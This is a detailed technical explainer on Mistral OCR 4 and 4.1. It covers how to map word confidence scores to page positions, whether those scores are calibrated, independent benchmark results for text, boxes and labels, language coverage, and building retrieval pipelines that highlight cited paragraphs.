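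In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested 17 open-source OCR systems on 175 pages from the archives of the Uruguayan dictatorship and found that some left out large portions of a page, at the beginning, middle or end. Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode had the lowest median character error rate, 1.72%, but its mean was 11.17% because it occasionally failed badly. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) attributes both omissions and invented text to models relying on patterns from their training when the visual evidence is weak, for example because of low resolution or an unfamiliar layout.

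A program can use the bounding boxes to look for text the model may have skipped, by checking for a lot of ink outside every box. This can catch a missing paragraph but not a missing word within a paragraph that has a box.

The position of the box has no score either. Kreuzberg, an OCR library, has separate scores for detecting a region of text and for reading it. OCR 4 scores only the content and the type, so a box that cuts off the last line of a paragraph can still have three high scores.

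Mistral also doesn't document a score for reading order or for whether a number is in the right table column. Docling lists a table score among its four component scores but marks it as not yet implemented, which suggests that table structure is hard to score.

### How to find a doubtful word on the page

Since words have no coordinates, a program has to find a doubtful word's block through the Markdown, which contains the text of both. The request needs `include_blocks` set to true and the granularity set to "word". Then, for each page:

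1. Search the Markdown for the `content` of the first block, and record where the match starts and ends.
2. Search for the next block's `content`, starting from the end of the previous match. Continue through the blocks in reading order.
3. For each doubtful word, add the length of its `text` to its `start_index` to get the position where it ends.
4. Find the block whose match overlaps the word, and use that block's bounding box.

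Suppose the eight-entry sample had two blocks, a title and a paragraph. The title's content, "Mistral OCR", would run from position 2 to 13 in the Markdown, and the paragraph from 15 to 47. The lowest-scoring word, "text", runs from 25 to 30, so it is in the paragraph.

Step 4 tests for overlap because of the leading spaces. The entry for "Mistral" starts at position 1, just before the title's match, so a program that checked only the starting position would find no block for that entry.

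The result is a box around a whole paragraph. A program can guess roughly where the word is in the box, since a word 60% of the way through a plain paragraph is probably about 60% of the way down. This won't work for tables.

The method can fail in several ways:

- Short or repeated text can match in the wrong place. A block that contains only "12" may match the end of "2012", and every later search then starts from the wrong position. Requiring whole-word matches prevents some of these errors.
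- The Markdown may contain marks that the block's `content` lacks. A missing "#" at the start of a heading does no harm, because the words after it still match. A difference in the middle of a block makes an exact search fail, and the program then has to ignore the marks or place the block between its neighbours.
- Image blocks have empty content, which matches anywhere, so the program should skip them.
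- If the request asks for tables separately, the page's Markdown has only a placeholder for each one. The program should take the words from the table's own list and use the `table_id` to find its block, with no text search.
- If the request asks for headers and footers separately, their text is no longer in the Markdown. The search may find nothing, or it may find the same phrase in the main text. Mistral documents word scores for pages and tables but not for these two fields.

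Anyone who needs word scores should probably leave headers and footers in the Markdown. A program can remove them later using their block type.

The code in Mistral's worked example colours each word by its score, and it's a useful model for handling the positions. It starts with the last word on the page and works backwards, because inserting a colour code shifts all the text after it. It also checks that the text at `start_index` matches the word in the list, and skips the word without a warning if it doesn't. That is fine for a display, but a review program should record the mismatch, or a doubtful word could be left out of the review queue.

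Developers may run into another problem if they rewrite this code in JavaScript, which usually counts an emoji as two characters where Python counts one. If `start_index` follows Python's count, as the example assumes, every position after an emoji will be wrong. Some rare Chinese characters have the same effect.

This matching is unnecessary if a reviewer needs only the paragraph and not the exact word. With the "block" setting, OCR 4.1 returns the lowest content score and the bounding box in the same block.

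## Can the confidence scores be trusted?

Mistral has published no evidence on whether the confidence scores are reliable. In the launch post, Mistral recommends the scores for "efficient use of human verifiers" and reports several benchmarks of the extracted text, but it doesn't say whether high-scoring words are right more often than low-scoring ones. The documentation for version 4.1 defines the scores but gives no error rates for them. There also seem to be no public independent tests. The best available evidence comes from other models that read text in images, and their results range from excellent to poor.

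### Calibration and ranking

Good confidence scores are well calibrated and rank words correctly, but some models' scores do only one of these. Well-calibrated scores match the share of outputs that are correct, so 90% of the words scored 0.9 are right. Scores rank words correctly when wrong words get lower scores than right ones.

Researchers usually measure ranking with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is how often a correct output scores higher than a wrong one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Munim and colleagues used it to compare their scoring rules.

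The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the words into bins by score, takes the gap between each bin's mean score and its accuracy, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σ (n / N) · |accuracy − mean score|

Here n is the number of words in a bin and N is the total number of words. Suppose a model reads 1,000 words, which fall into two bins. In the first bin, of 900 words, the mean score is 0.99 and 97% of the words are right. In the second, of 100 words, the mean score is 0.80 and 60% are right. The ECE is 0.9 · 0.02 + 0.1 · 0.20 = 0.018 + 0.020 = 0.038.

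Taken literally, these scores imply 29 errors (9 in the large group and 20 in the small one), but there are 67, even though the ECE is only 0.038. Anyone who used the scores to estimate how many mistakes remain in an archive would get a number that is far too low.

A review queue that starts with the lowest scores can still work well. The 100 low-scoring words contain 40 of the 67 errors, so a person who checks only those words finds 60% of the errors by reading 10% of the text. Halving every score would raise the ECE to about 0.45 but wouldn't change the order of the queue.

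The reverse is also possible. If the model gave all 1,000 words a score of 0.933, its overall accuracy, the ECE would be zero, but the scores wouldn't show the reviewer which words to check first.

Ferdous (2026) found something similar in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, which tested a small vision-language model on identifying dishes in food photographs. The model's stated numerical confidence had an ECE of just 0.011, but its AUROC was 0.56. The model's token probabilities had a worse ECE, 0.053, but an AUROC of 0.95.

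Poor calibration is by far the easier of the two faults to fix. *Can You Trust the Confidence?* (2026) tested seven models on 1,346 deliberately degraded versions of documents and found calibration ranging from near-perfect to severely overconfident. A correction fitted to each model rescaled the scores without changing measures based on their order. Rescaling can't help a model that scores its mistakes as high as its correct readings.

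### How well token probabilities flag errors in other models

The studies below tested token probabilities, which are probably also the source of Mistral OCR 4's confidence scores. None of them tested OCR 4 itself.

The most encouraging result comes from the Bangladeshi land registers. Munim and colleagues trained a small open model on about 41,000 index pages and tested it on 5,122 pages from villages it had not seen. For the register number, the lowest token probability gave an AUROC of 0.96. They gave a page only a quick check if every field reached 0.99, and a full review otherwise. Of the 2,702 pages that qualified for the quick check, 19 contained an error. The other 97% of pages with errors went to full review.

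The results varied by village, though. In five of the fifteen villages, fewer than 99% of the passed pages were correct, and in the worst village only 96% were. Three of the five had fewer than 60 passed pages, so chance may explain some of this. The share of pages that passed ranged from 17% to 88%.

The result was much weaker on invoices. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) tested whether the average token log-probability could flag errors in the fields GPT-4o extracted from 267 business invoices. The AUROC was 0.705 and the ECE 0.245. About 73% of the fields were correct, so a model that gave every field a confidence of 0.98 would have had about the same ECE. Asking five times and counting how often the answers agreed raised the AUROC only to 0.744.

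Averaging the token probabilities doesn't explain much of the gap between the two studies, because in the land registers the average did nearly as well as the minimum. The tasks probably explain more. GPT-4o could read every character correctly and still mistake the delivery date for the invoice date, and token probabilities may not reveal that kind of error. The land-register model had also trained on tens of thousands of pages of the same kind. OCR 4 falls between these two models, because Mistral built it for reading documents but not for any one customer's documents.

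Studies differ even on the best way to use token probabilities. In *Can You Trust the Confidence?*, the first token's probability was consistently a better signal than the average, but for the land registers the average was better.

Filtering out low-scoring outputs also misses some of the worst errors. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, gave models cropped photographs of single words and counted severe failures. A failure was severe if correcting the output would take at least twice as many edits as the true text has characters, which usually means the model kept writing text that wasn't there. LLaVA-Phi3, a general-purpose model, failed this way on 33.7 crops per thousand. After a filter withheld the 10% of outputs with the lowest token probabilities, the rate was still 19.6 per thousand.

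Gong and colleagues got far better results with another check. They ran each crop through the model five times, shifting or resizing it slightly, and accepted the text only if enough of the readings agreed and its length was plausible. This withheld about as many outputs as the probability filter and left 0.3 severe failures per thousand. GLM-OCR, which is specialised for OCR and so closer to Mistral's model, had a much lower rate of severe failures to begin with, 3.7 per thousand. The probability filter reduced it to 2.2 and the repeated readings to 0.7. A user of OCR 4 could try the same check on important pages, at several times the price.

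*Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha et al., 2025) used token probabilities to decide when a model should decline to answer questions about text in images and video. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the decision was right about 67% of the time. Small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations did better, which suggests that the activations contain useful information about the model's errors that the token probabilities don't. API users can't access those activations.

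### Why a wrong reading can score high

Context can give a barely legible word a high score, as with "Yours sincerely". In idealised form, the model multiplies each reading's fit to the image by its likelihood in that context:

p(text | image) ∝ p(image | text) · p(text)

Suppose a faint contract names a Mr Jonson, and the image fits "Jonson" four times as well as "Johnson". If "Johnson" is fifty times as common in the model's training text, the odds are 50 to 4 in favour of "Johnson", a probability of 0.93. The model gets the name wrong and gives it a high score. On a clean scan, the image might fit "Jonson" a thousand times better, making the odds 1,000 to 50 in favour of the correct name. Real models learn to do something like this calculation, though they don't carry it out explicitly.

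Typos are a similar case, because the correct spelling is nearly always more common than the error. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 systems on perfectly legible images of 1,455 one-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean, with about 5% of the characters altered. Some words had their inner letters scrambled, so that "standard" became "sdanartd". When olmOCR-2-7B got a scrambled English word wrong, it had restored the original spelling 59% of the time. Tesseract, a traditional OCR program, and Google's Gemini-3-Flash never did.

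These percentages are shares of the errors. olmOCR got only 4.8% of the scrambled words wrong, so it "corrected" about 3% of all scrambled words. Scrambled words also affected the unaltered words on the same page. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the error rate on unaltered words rose from 0.4% to 2.9% when the page contained scrambled ones.

Lee and colleagues didn't record confidence scores, so their study shows that models rewrite text but not what scores the rewritten words receive. However, olmOCR was the model whose whole-word errors depended less on the image in the Ancient Greek experiments, which fits the idea that learned language patterns support such readings.

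Instructions don't reliably stop models from correcting spelling. Gardella and colleagues told the models to preserve the spelling of the Uruguayan documents, but Qwen 3.6 still corrected the misspelling "avejas", while leaving "permamentes" as it was. A historian who found "permamentes" intact might wrongly conclude that the model had copied everything else as written.

Models are more likely to guess at text when the page is damaged, though training can reduce this. In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on blurred and partly hidden identity cards, invoices and prescriptions. A 7-billion-parameter model they had trained to avoid guessing beat GPT-4o by about 28 percentage points on accuracy without invented text. Mistral hasn't said whether it trained OCR 4 to avoid guessing.

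Digits and codes are hard for a different reason. Context gives little help, since the rest of an invoice number can't be used to tell whether a smudged digit is a 3 or an 8. The lack of context hurts accuracy but can improve ranking, because if the image leaves two digits about equally likely, the probability of either is near 0.5 and the error is easy to flag. That may be why the scores worked so well on the land registers, where most errors were misread digits.

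The flag fails in at least three situations:

- Some numbers do have habits behind them. A model may expect this year's date, or a price that ends in 99.
- A code can resemble a word. According to *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025), models that read meaningful words accurately fail when meaningless strings replace them. A part number such as "B0SS-17", with a zero, could easily come out as "BOSS-17".
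- An 8 whose left side has faded may look exactly like a 3. The model then reads the image correctly and has no reason for doubt. Kumar makes the same point about models that confidently copy noise left by an earlier OCR step.

A reviewer is also less likely to notice a wrong digit than a wrong word. "Jonhson" looks odd on its own, but 48713 looks as plausible as 48213 until someone compares it with the page.

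### How to test the scores

A user can test OCR 4's scores without access to the inside of the model:

1. Draw pages at random from one kind of document in one language, such as scanned French invoices. It's better to check a few paragraphs on each of many pages than every word on a few, because words on the same page share a scan and a typeface and tend to go wrong together.
2. Request word scores, using the exact model name `mistral-ocr-4-1`. The name `mistral-ocr-latest` always points to the newest model, so the results could mix two versions.
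3. Have someone transcribe the text from the image, typos included, without seeing the OCR output. Ask a second person to settle the disagreements, because typists make mistakes too. When Munim and colleagues timed experienced operators, 4 of 60 hand-typed index pages differed from the reference.
4. Match the two texts and mark each scored word right or wrong. Ignore the entries for line breaks, and count skipped words separately.
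5. Sort the words into bins by score, with narrow bins near the top, and compare each bin's mean score with its accuracy.
6. Sort the words from the lowest score to the highest and count how many of the errors fall in the first 5% and 10%.
7. Read every wrong word in the top bin, and keep separate tallies for names, numbers and ordinary text.

The narrow bins in step 5 matter because most scores will probably be close to 1. With ten equal bins, every score from 0.9 to 1 goes into the same bin. The 900 high-scoring words from the earlier example might consist of 600 with a mean score of 0.999, of which 99.5% are right, and 300 with a mean score of 0.972, of which 92% are right. A single bin would hide that 24 of the 27 errors are in the 300 lower-scoring words.

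AWS Labs' *confidence evaluation* describes a tool that computes AUROC, ECE and the share of errors caught by reviewing a given amount of data. In its example, reviewing the 10% of the data with the lowest confidence scores catches 55% of the errors.

The sample needs to be large enough for the top bin to contain some errors. If 1% of the words in a bin are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 5% chance of containing no errors (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). So 300 words without a mistake are fair evidence that the error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 are needed to show that it is below 0.1%. Because errors cluster on bad pages, the samples actually need to be somewhat larger.

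If the scores rank words well but are poorly calibrated, a program can use the bins to correct them. If words scored around 0.97 are right 92% of the time, it can treat 0.97 as 0.92. Kumar applied a more refined version of this method to a score that combined several signals, which cut the ECE from 0.199 to 0.034 and barely changed the AUROC. The same method works for block type scores, but it requires a person's labels instead of the transcription and a separate request at the "block" setting. The section on human review covers how to choose a review threshold from such results.

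Customers have to repeat the test for each document type, language and model version. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that a technique for reducing invented text made two Qwen models more accurate in Ancient Greek but less accurate in Arabic, so good results in one script are weak evidence of good results in another. How a customer runs the model may matter too. When Ferdous compressed a small model to save memory, its accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points, but the AUROC of its token probabilities fell from 0.95 to 0.80. A company that hosts OCR 4 itself should test its own installation rather than rely on results from Mistral's API.

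The machine-learning paper that Mistral uses as its sample document is about this problem. In it, Saurabh Garg and colleagues note that a model calibrated on one kind of data is generally not calibrated on another. They propose a simple check to use between full tests. It sets a threshold so that the share of sample words scoring above it equals the accuracy measured by hand. If 97% of the words in the sample were right, 97% of them score above the threshold. If that share drops to 90% in new documents, accuracy has probably fallen to about 90% too. Garg and colleagues also proved that no method of this kind works without assumptions about how the documents have changed, so a drop is a good reason to transcribe some new pages, but a steady share doesn't prove that accuracy has held.

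## How accurate are the text, the boxes and the labels?

Published tests cover OCR 4's text fairly well, its boxes thinly and its labels hardly at all. Mistral's launch figures, which cover the text and its formatting, put OCR 4 ahead of most or all of the systems it was compared with, but independent tests place it in the middle of the rankings or lower.

### The blind comparison

Mistral collected more than 600 documents in over 12 languages from outside vendors, to represent real use in industry. Independent annotators ranked OCR 4's output against each competitor's on each document, without knowing which system had produced which. Against each competitor, they preferred OCR 4 on most documents, and its win rates averaged 72%.

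With 600 documents, chance would rarely shift a 72% win rate by more than about four points. The larger uncertainty is how far the result applies to other documents, since Mistral chose these ones and hasn't published them. The launch post also doesn't give the annotators' criteria or the rule for counting ties.

A win also doesn't show how large the difference was. An annotator might prefer a neatly formatted page with one wrong digit to a plainer page with none, particularly if the digit is in row 30 of a table. Mistral reported a similar win rate for OCR 3, 74%, but only against OCR 2.

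### What the benchmark scores measure

OCR 4 scored 85.20 on olmOCR-Bench, 93.07 on OmniDocBench and 0.98 on Crawl Multilingual, an internal test. Mistral tested all the competitors itself, so a poor setting could have lowered a rival's score without outsiders noticing. One reader in the Hacker News thread on the launch objected that the bar charts had truncated axes, which make small leads look large.

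olmOCR-Bench consists of tests that a page either passes or fails, which *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) compares to the tests programmers write for software. One test might check that a sentence appears in the output, another that one paragraph comes before another. Nanonets' *Mistral Small 4* lists its categories, which include tables, old scans, multi-column pages, and headers and footers. Mistral claims the top score only among the models it tested.

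OmniDocBench compares the whole output with a reference. Ouyang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *OmniDocBench*, drew its pages from nine kinds of document, including newspapers, exam papers and handwritten notes. CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark results, gives the formula for the overall score:

Score = ((1 − text edit distance) · 100 + table score + formula score) / 3

The edit distance is roughly the share of characters that someone would have to change. The table score (TEDS) compares table structure and cell contents, and the formula score (CDM) compares the symbols as displayed.

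The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba, reports an edit distance of 0.0261, a table score of 95.16 and a formula score of 97.66 for its model. Converting the edit distance to a text score of 100 × (1 − 0.0261) = 97.39 and averaging the three scores gives an overall score of 96.74.

OCR 4's score of 93.07 is close to the top in late 2026. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) lists scores of 96.83 for Xiaomi's model and 96.87 for TeleOCR on version 1.6 of the benchmark. Alibaba's table for the same version has fourteen models scoring higher than OCR 4. Mistral didn't specify which version it used, so the comparison is approximate.

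Neither benchmark's overall score includes box positions or confidence scores. OmniDocBench's pages have layout labels that researchers can use for separate tests, but the overall score doesn't use them, so the 93.07 doesn't measure whether boxes are in the right place.

### The five scoring faults

Mistral checked the cases where OCR 4 lost points and concluded that most were faults in the scoring. It lists five kinds:

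- Some reference texts are wrong. In one, a cited author's name is misspelled, although the model read it correctly from the page.
- Two pieces of LaTeX code can produce the same formula but count as different.
- A model may return one long equation where the reference has several short ones, or the reverse.
- Words split across two columns, and assumptions about column order, can make a correct reading look out of order.
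- Some tests confuse a page's title with its header.

The last fault involves block types. Suppose a report has the running header "Annual Review" and the same words as the title on its first page. The benchmark requires headers and footers to be absent, so Mistral removes them from the output before scoring and correctly keeps the title. The page then fails the test for the header's absence because "Annual Review" still appears in the title.

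However, the same test would also fail, and fairly, if OCR 4 had labelled the running header as a `title`, because Mistral's clean-up would then have missed it. The test checks only the text, so someone has to look at the page to tell the two cases apart. Mistral did this, but it hasn't published the cases or counted them by type.

Benchmarks treat headers and footers differently. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that olmOCR-Bench requires models to leave them out and OmniDocBench ignores them, while its own benchmark counts them as content. OCR 4 keeps headers and footers in the Markdown by default, so its olmOCR-Bench score describes output that a user gets only after removing them.

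Outside sources support some of Mistral's other complaints. Doulcet and colleagues also treat a hyphen left over from a line break as harmless, and found that older measures often penalise harmless differences in table formatting. Version 1.6 of OmniDocBench is less sensitive to how a model divides up the page, which should reduce the equation-splitting problem. The complaint about equivalent LaTeX is harder to reconcile with OmniDocBench, because its formula score is meant to ignore differences in how the same formula is written.

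Mistral says the faults more often penalise correct output than reward wrong output. That may be true, but Mistral was auditing its own model's results and had little reason to check the points OCR 4 won as closely. Other models score above 96 despite the same faults, so the faults don't explain the gap unless they lower OCR 4's score more than theirs.

A better defence of OCR 4 is that a high OmniDocBench score doesn't carry over well to other documents. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 scores 96.34 there but only 73.5 for text and 73.0 for tables on ParseBench-2, where OCR 4.1 gets 85.1 and 81.8. (The treatment of headers may account for some of the difference in text.)

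### Independent results for version 4.1

*ParseBench-2* has the most detailed results for the current version. It covers 4,317 pages and gives extra weight to errors that could mislead a reader. A single critical error, such as a wrong amount, is supposed to lower a page's score by at least ten points out of 100, however long the page is.

| Part of the test | OCR 4.1 | Best document parser |
|---|---|---|
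| Text | 85.1 | 91.1 |
| Formatting | 82.0 | 93.6 |
| Tables | 81.8 | 94.6 |
| Charts | 1.2 | 92.6 |
| Visual grounding (boxes) | 81.8 | 88.6 |
| Forms | 75.2 | 81.8 |
| Overall | 67.8 | 90.1 |

OCR 4.1 came 17th of 19 parser configurations. Its chart score of 1.2 explains much of this. By default, OCR 4.1 returns a chart as a picture and doesn't try to extract the numbers, so the score reflects that default rather than how accurately it reads. Without charts, its average would be 81.2, which would still rank only 13th.

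LlamaIndex, the company behind the benchmark, sells a competing parser that takes the top three places. Its staff also decided how serious each error was. Both are good reasons to distrust small differences in rank, though only a large bias would explain the 13-point gap on tables.

The results for particular kinds of page are more useful than the rank. OCR 4.1 scored 88.4 on financial tables but 64.0 on very dense ones. On pages with crossed-out text it scored 25.3, against 94.5 for the overall leader. If the output omits the line through a deleted clause, the clause seems to still apply, so anyone processing marked-up contracts should check this first.

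OCR 4.1 made about two critical errors per page, compared with 0.63 for the leader. Turning on annotations raised its chart score to 29.8, but also raised critical errors to about seven per page. In this mode, it invented a table of percentages on a page that had none. That output scored 98.6 out of 100 on an older measure and 58.7 on ParseBench-2. The table may have come from the separate vision model that annotates images, not from the OCR model.

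Users have also found invented text when they weren't using annotations, at least in 4.0. One user in the Hacker News thread *Mistral OCR 4.1*, opened by spelk, described whole sentences that the model had made up in the middle of a page. The user found them by having Claude compare the text with the image. Another user in the launch thread complained that OCR 4 had changed every double quotation mark to a single one.

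Other users had better results. One got good output from scanned magazines with unusual layouts, and another found that Mistral's OCR correctly read a batch of handwritten email addresses after ChatGPT had needed many corrections. These reports are useful for deciding what to test, but they can't show how common such results are.

### Are the boxes in the right place?

Researchers usually score layout detection by mean average precision (mAP), which tests position and label together. For one label, such as `table`, the calculation goes like this:

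1. Sort the model's table boxes from the most confident to the least.
2. Go down the list and count a box as a hit if its intersection over union with an unclaimed reference table reaches a threshold, such as 0.5.
3. At each hit, calculate the precision, which is the share of boxes so far that are hits.
4. Add up these precisions and divide by the number of reference tables.

Suppose a document has four tables and the model returns five table boxes, which are, in order, a hit, a hit, a miss, a hit and a miss. The precisions at the three hits are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the table the model did not find adds 0, so the average precision is 2.75/4, or 0.69.

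The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all labels, usually averaged again over ten overlap (IoU) thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Rare labels count as much as common ones, so thousands of correctly detected paragraphs don't make up for missed signatures.

The best Docling detector that Livathinos and colleagues trained reached 78% mAP. Pfitzmann and colleagues found that agreement between people who labelled the same DocLayNet pages was only 82–83%. Mistral hasn't published an mAP for OCR 4.

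Such a test would be hard to run fairly. DocLayNet has a separate box for each list item, so OCR 4's single box around a whole list would count as one false positive and several misses. Version 4.0 also had no block scores for sorting the boxes, though the block type score in 4.1 could be used for this.

Some recent tests avoid the sorting problem by using F1, which combines the share of boxes that are correct with the share of reference regions found. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* gives F1 scores for detecting figures on 182 pages, with a threshold of 0.5. Alibaba's own model scored 91.0, MinerU2.5-Pro 85.0 and HunyuanOCR-1.5 48.2. The test didn't include OCR 4.

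The best public evidence on OCR 4's boxes is therefore the visual grounding score in *ParseBench-2*, which covers 535 pages. OCR 4.1 scored 81.8, which is 13th among the parsers but higher than 14 of the 16 general vision model configurations tested. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, scored 91.4 for text but 57.9 for grounding, so reading a page well and locating its contents seem to be fairly separate skills.

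The score isn't the percentage of boxes in the right place, because Doulcet and colleagues weight the errors by severity:

| How serious | Examples |
|---|---|
| Critical | Missing the largest paragraph; five paragraphs in one box; the right box with the wrong text; boxes with an overlap of about 0.45 |
| Major | A table box that cuts off the header row; one box over two columns; boxes with an overlap of about 0.64 |
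| Harmless | Boxes 1.5 points off; two paragraphs in one box; a paragraph split into lines |

An error of 1.5 points is about four pixels at 200 dpi, too small to matter for highlighting. Wrong text in the right box also lowers the score, so some of OCR 4.1's losses may come from reading errors. The overall figure combines these with badly placed boxes, so it doesn't measure how often a box cuts off a line.

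### The labels

There seems to be no published measurement of how often OCR 4 chooses the right block type. *ParseBench-2* doesn't measure this, because its grounding score doesn't penalize wrong labels. A parser could label every table as a picture without lowering that score.

Two results are indirect evidence of label accuracy. OCR 4.1 scored 96.5 on a set of 100 pages chosen to test headings, which suggests it's good at telling headings from body text. But this test used the headings in the output text, not the `title` labels on blocks. The header and footer tests in olmOCR-Bench depend partly on labels, as explained above, but Mistral published only the overall score.

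The most specific report about labels comes from a Hacker News user who was converting a chapter of *Bleak House* into an e-book. The model tagged the header, titles and references correctly every time. It labelled the line numbers in the right margin as `aside_text` three times out of five, but always kept them apart from the main text. This is encouraging for printed novels, but it's very weak evidence of how well the model labels other kinds of documents, such as insurance forms.

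Users who test the labels themselves should measure accuracy separately for each type. If 80% of the blocks in a collection are paragraphs, a model that labels everything `text` is right 80% of the time but can't find signatures. Recording which wrong label the model assigned is also useful, because a caption labelled `text` does little harm in most uses, but a paragraph labelled `header` may disappear when a program removes the headers.

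### How many languages does it read?

Mistral claims that the model supports 170 languages and performs strongly in more than 40. Both claims can be true if it reads only about a quarter of its languages well. The smaller number is the safer guide for anyone choosing a product.

The published evidence covers even fewer languages. Mistral describes its internal test results for eight language groups and says that OCR 4 leads in all of them, with its largest lead in a "specialized" group that includes Hindi, Georgian and Tamil.

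The best independent check is MDPBench, whose public part has 2,720 images in 17 language categories. OCR 4.0 scored 78.2 on it, tenth of the 21 models that *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* compares. Alibaba's own model came first with 88.8.

These results support part of Mistral's claim. OCR 4.0 scored 80.0 on Latin scripts and 76.1 on others, a drop of about four points. GLM-OCR dropped by 24 points and GPT-5.2 by 14, so some competitors degrade sharply, as Mistral says. OCR 4.0 lost more points on photographs than on non-Latin scripts, scoring 75.2 on photographs and 87.5 on digital documents.

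Handwriting in less common scripts is probably even harder. A user in the launch thread found that OCR 4 read ordinary Malayalam handwriting accurately but misidentified a slightly different style as Kannada, another South Indian script. Sarvam, an Indian model, read the same sample with one error. Malayalam and Kannada are in the group where Mistral reports its widest lead.

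## What changes in document search and cited answers?

Companies often convert documents to text so that staff can ask questions about them. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds relevant passages, called chunks, and a language model writes an answer from them. Such a system can already cite the page an answer came from with earlier versions of Mistral OCR, and OCR 4's blocks let it highlight the paragraph as well.

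### A pipeline built on Markdown

Mistral's *Concepts*, an introductory notebook for developers, contains a typical pipeline that uses only the Markdown output:

1. The OCR model converts each page to Markdown.
2. A splitter cuts the Markdown into chunks of up to 5,048 characters, with 50 characters of overlap between neighbours.
3. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of about 1,000 numbers that represents its meaning.
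4. A database stores the text, the numbers, and details such as the filename and page number.

When someone asks a question, the system ranks the chunks once by keyword and once by similarity of meaning. It then adds up 1/(60 + rank) for each chunk across the two lists.

Suppose a tenant asks when the landlord can raise the rent. The rent review clause comes second in both lists and scores 1/62 + 1/62 = 0.0323. A definition of "rent" comes first by keyword and fourth by meaning, and scores 1/61 + 1/64 = 0.0320. The clause ranks just above the definition, and the language model answers from it.

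The system can now cite page 12 of the lease, but the tenant still has to find the clause. A 500-word page has only about 3,000 characters, so the chunk may well be the whole page. Smaller chunks narrow the search, and the examples for Chonkie, a text-splitting library, set the chunk size to 512 or 1,024. But even small chunks don't include their position on the page. deepset documents a converter that joins Mistral's pages with form feed characters, which preserve page boundaries but not positions within a page.

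A viewer can often find the passage in a PDF exported from Word by searching the file's own text. A scan usually has no such text, so scans benefit most from OCR 4's boxes.

### Building chunks from blocks

With `include_blocks` set to true, a program can build chunks from the blocks and ignore the page's Markdown:

1. Remove the `header` and `footer` blocks.
2. Start a new chunk at each `title`, and copy the title into every chunk of that section.
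3. Add paragraphs and lists in reading order until the chunk reaches its size limit. Split a block only if it exceeds the limit by itself.
4. Keep each table or piece of code whole, together with its caption.
5. Put each figure in a chunk with its caption. An image block has no text, so the caption may be the only thing a search can match.
6. Put sidebars and bibliographies in their own chunks, or leave the bibliographies out.

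Removing headers can greatly affect keyword search. BM25, the keyword method in Mistral's notebook, gives less weight to words that appear in many chunks. In a common version, the weight is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)), where N is the number of chunks and n is how many contain the word. If 5 of a lease's 40 chunks contain "rent", its weight is 2.0. If every page has the header "Rent and Service Charge Agreement", all 40 chunks contain "rent" and its weight drops to 0.01.

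OCR 3 could already separate headers and footers, so this gain isn't new. A program can avoid losing paragraphs mislabelled as headers by removing a header only when roughly the same text appears on several pages. A header that contains a case number or a policy period is worth storing once for the whole document.

If a table is too long for the embedding model, a program can split it by row and repeat the column headings in each part. Each part keeps the bounding box of the whole table, since OCR 4 has no boxes for rows.

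For the rent clause, the stored record might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Text | "7. Rent review", followed by the clause |
| File | `lease-14.pdf`, with a checksum to detect later changes |
| First block | Page index 11, `title`, (200, 840) to (700, 880) |
| Second block | Page index 11, `text`, (200, 900) to (1500, 1140) |
| Page image | 1,700 by 2,200 pixels |
| Model | `mistral-ocr-4-1` |

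The twelfth page has index 11 because Mistral counts from zero. The printed page number may differ from both, for example if the lease starts after a cover letter, so the citation should make clear which number it uses.

### From the question to the highlight

The search works as before, but the program now gives the language model a short label for each block, such as "B7" for the rent clause. It instructs the model to put the label after every sentence that relies on that block. When the answer comes back, the program looks up B7, finds its page index, 11, and its bounding box, and draws that box on the page.

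The model should never write the coordinates, because it could get a digit wrong. Labelling blocks instead of chunks also keeps the highlight small. If a chunk contains a title and four paragraphs, the tenant sees only the cited paragraph highlighted.

LlamaIndex, whose tools can draw similar highlights, tells developers to parse a document and produce its page images at the same dpi so that the boxes line up with the text.

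### What a highlight proves

A highlight shows where the cited passage is, so the tenant can read the original page instead of the OCR text and may notice a misread date or a clause that someone crossed out by hand. Seeing the page is useful because OCR 4.1 did badly on crossed-out text in *ParseBench-2*.

A highlight doesn't show that the answer follows from the passage. Suppose clause 7 of a lease lets the landlord raise the rent once a year, but clause 31 suspends increases until 2028. If the assistant answers "once a year" and highlights clause 7, the highlight is correct, but the answer is wrong because it ignores the suspension.

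A language model can also answer from its general knowledge and then cite a passage on the same subject. A yellow rectangle around that passage may make the answer look more trustworthy than a page number alone would.

Developers can have a program ask the model for an exact quotation and confirm that the words appear in the cited block. This catches invented quotations but not bad reasoning. In Mistral's *Agentic Search*, a set of search tools for AI agents, the model can also open neighbouring chunks or search the same document for an exact phrase. A search for "rent" might then find clause 31.

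Some answers have no passage to highlight. If the assistant says that a lease has no break clause, the evidence is the whole document, and the assistant would give the same answer if the OCR model had skipped the clause.

### Paragraphs that continue elsewhere

If a paragraph runs over a page break and the program puts its two halves in separate chunks, a search may find "The landlord may increase the rent" without the condition on the next page.

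A simple rule is to join two `text` blocks if the first doesn't end with a full stop or similar mark and the second starts with a lower-case letter. The program should skip any headers, footers, figures and captions between them. The rule misses continuations that start with a name, and it works less well in German, where every noun has a capital.

Where text is split at a hyphen, "certifi-" and "cates" should become "certificates", but "long-" and "term" should become "long-term". Checking which form appears elsewhere in the document settles many cases.

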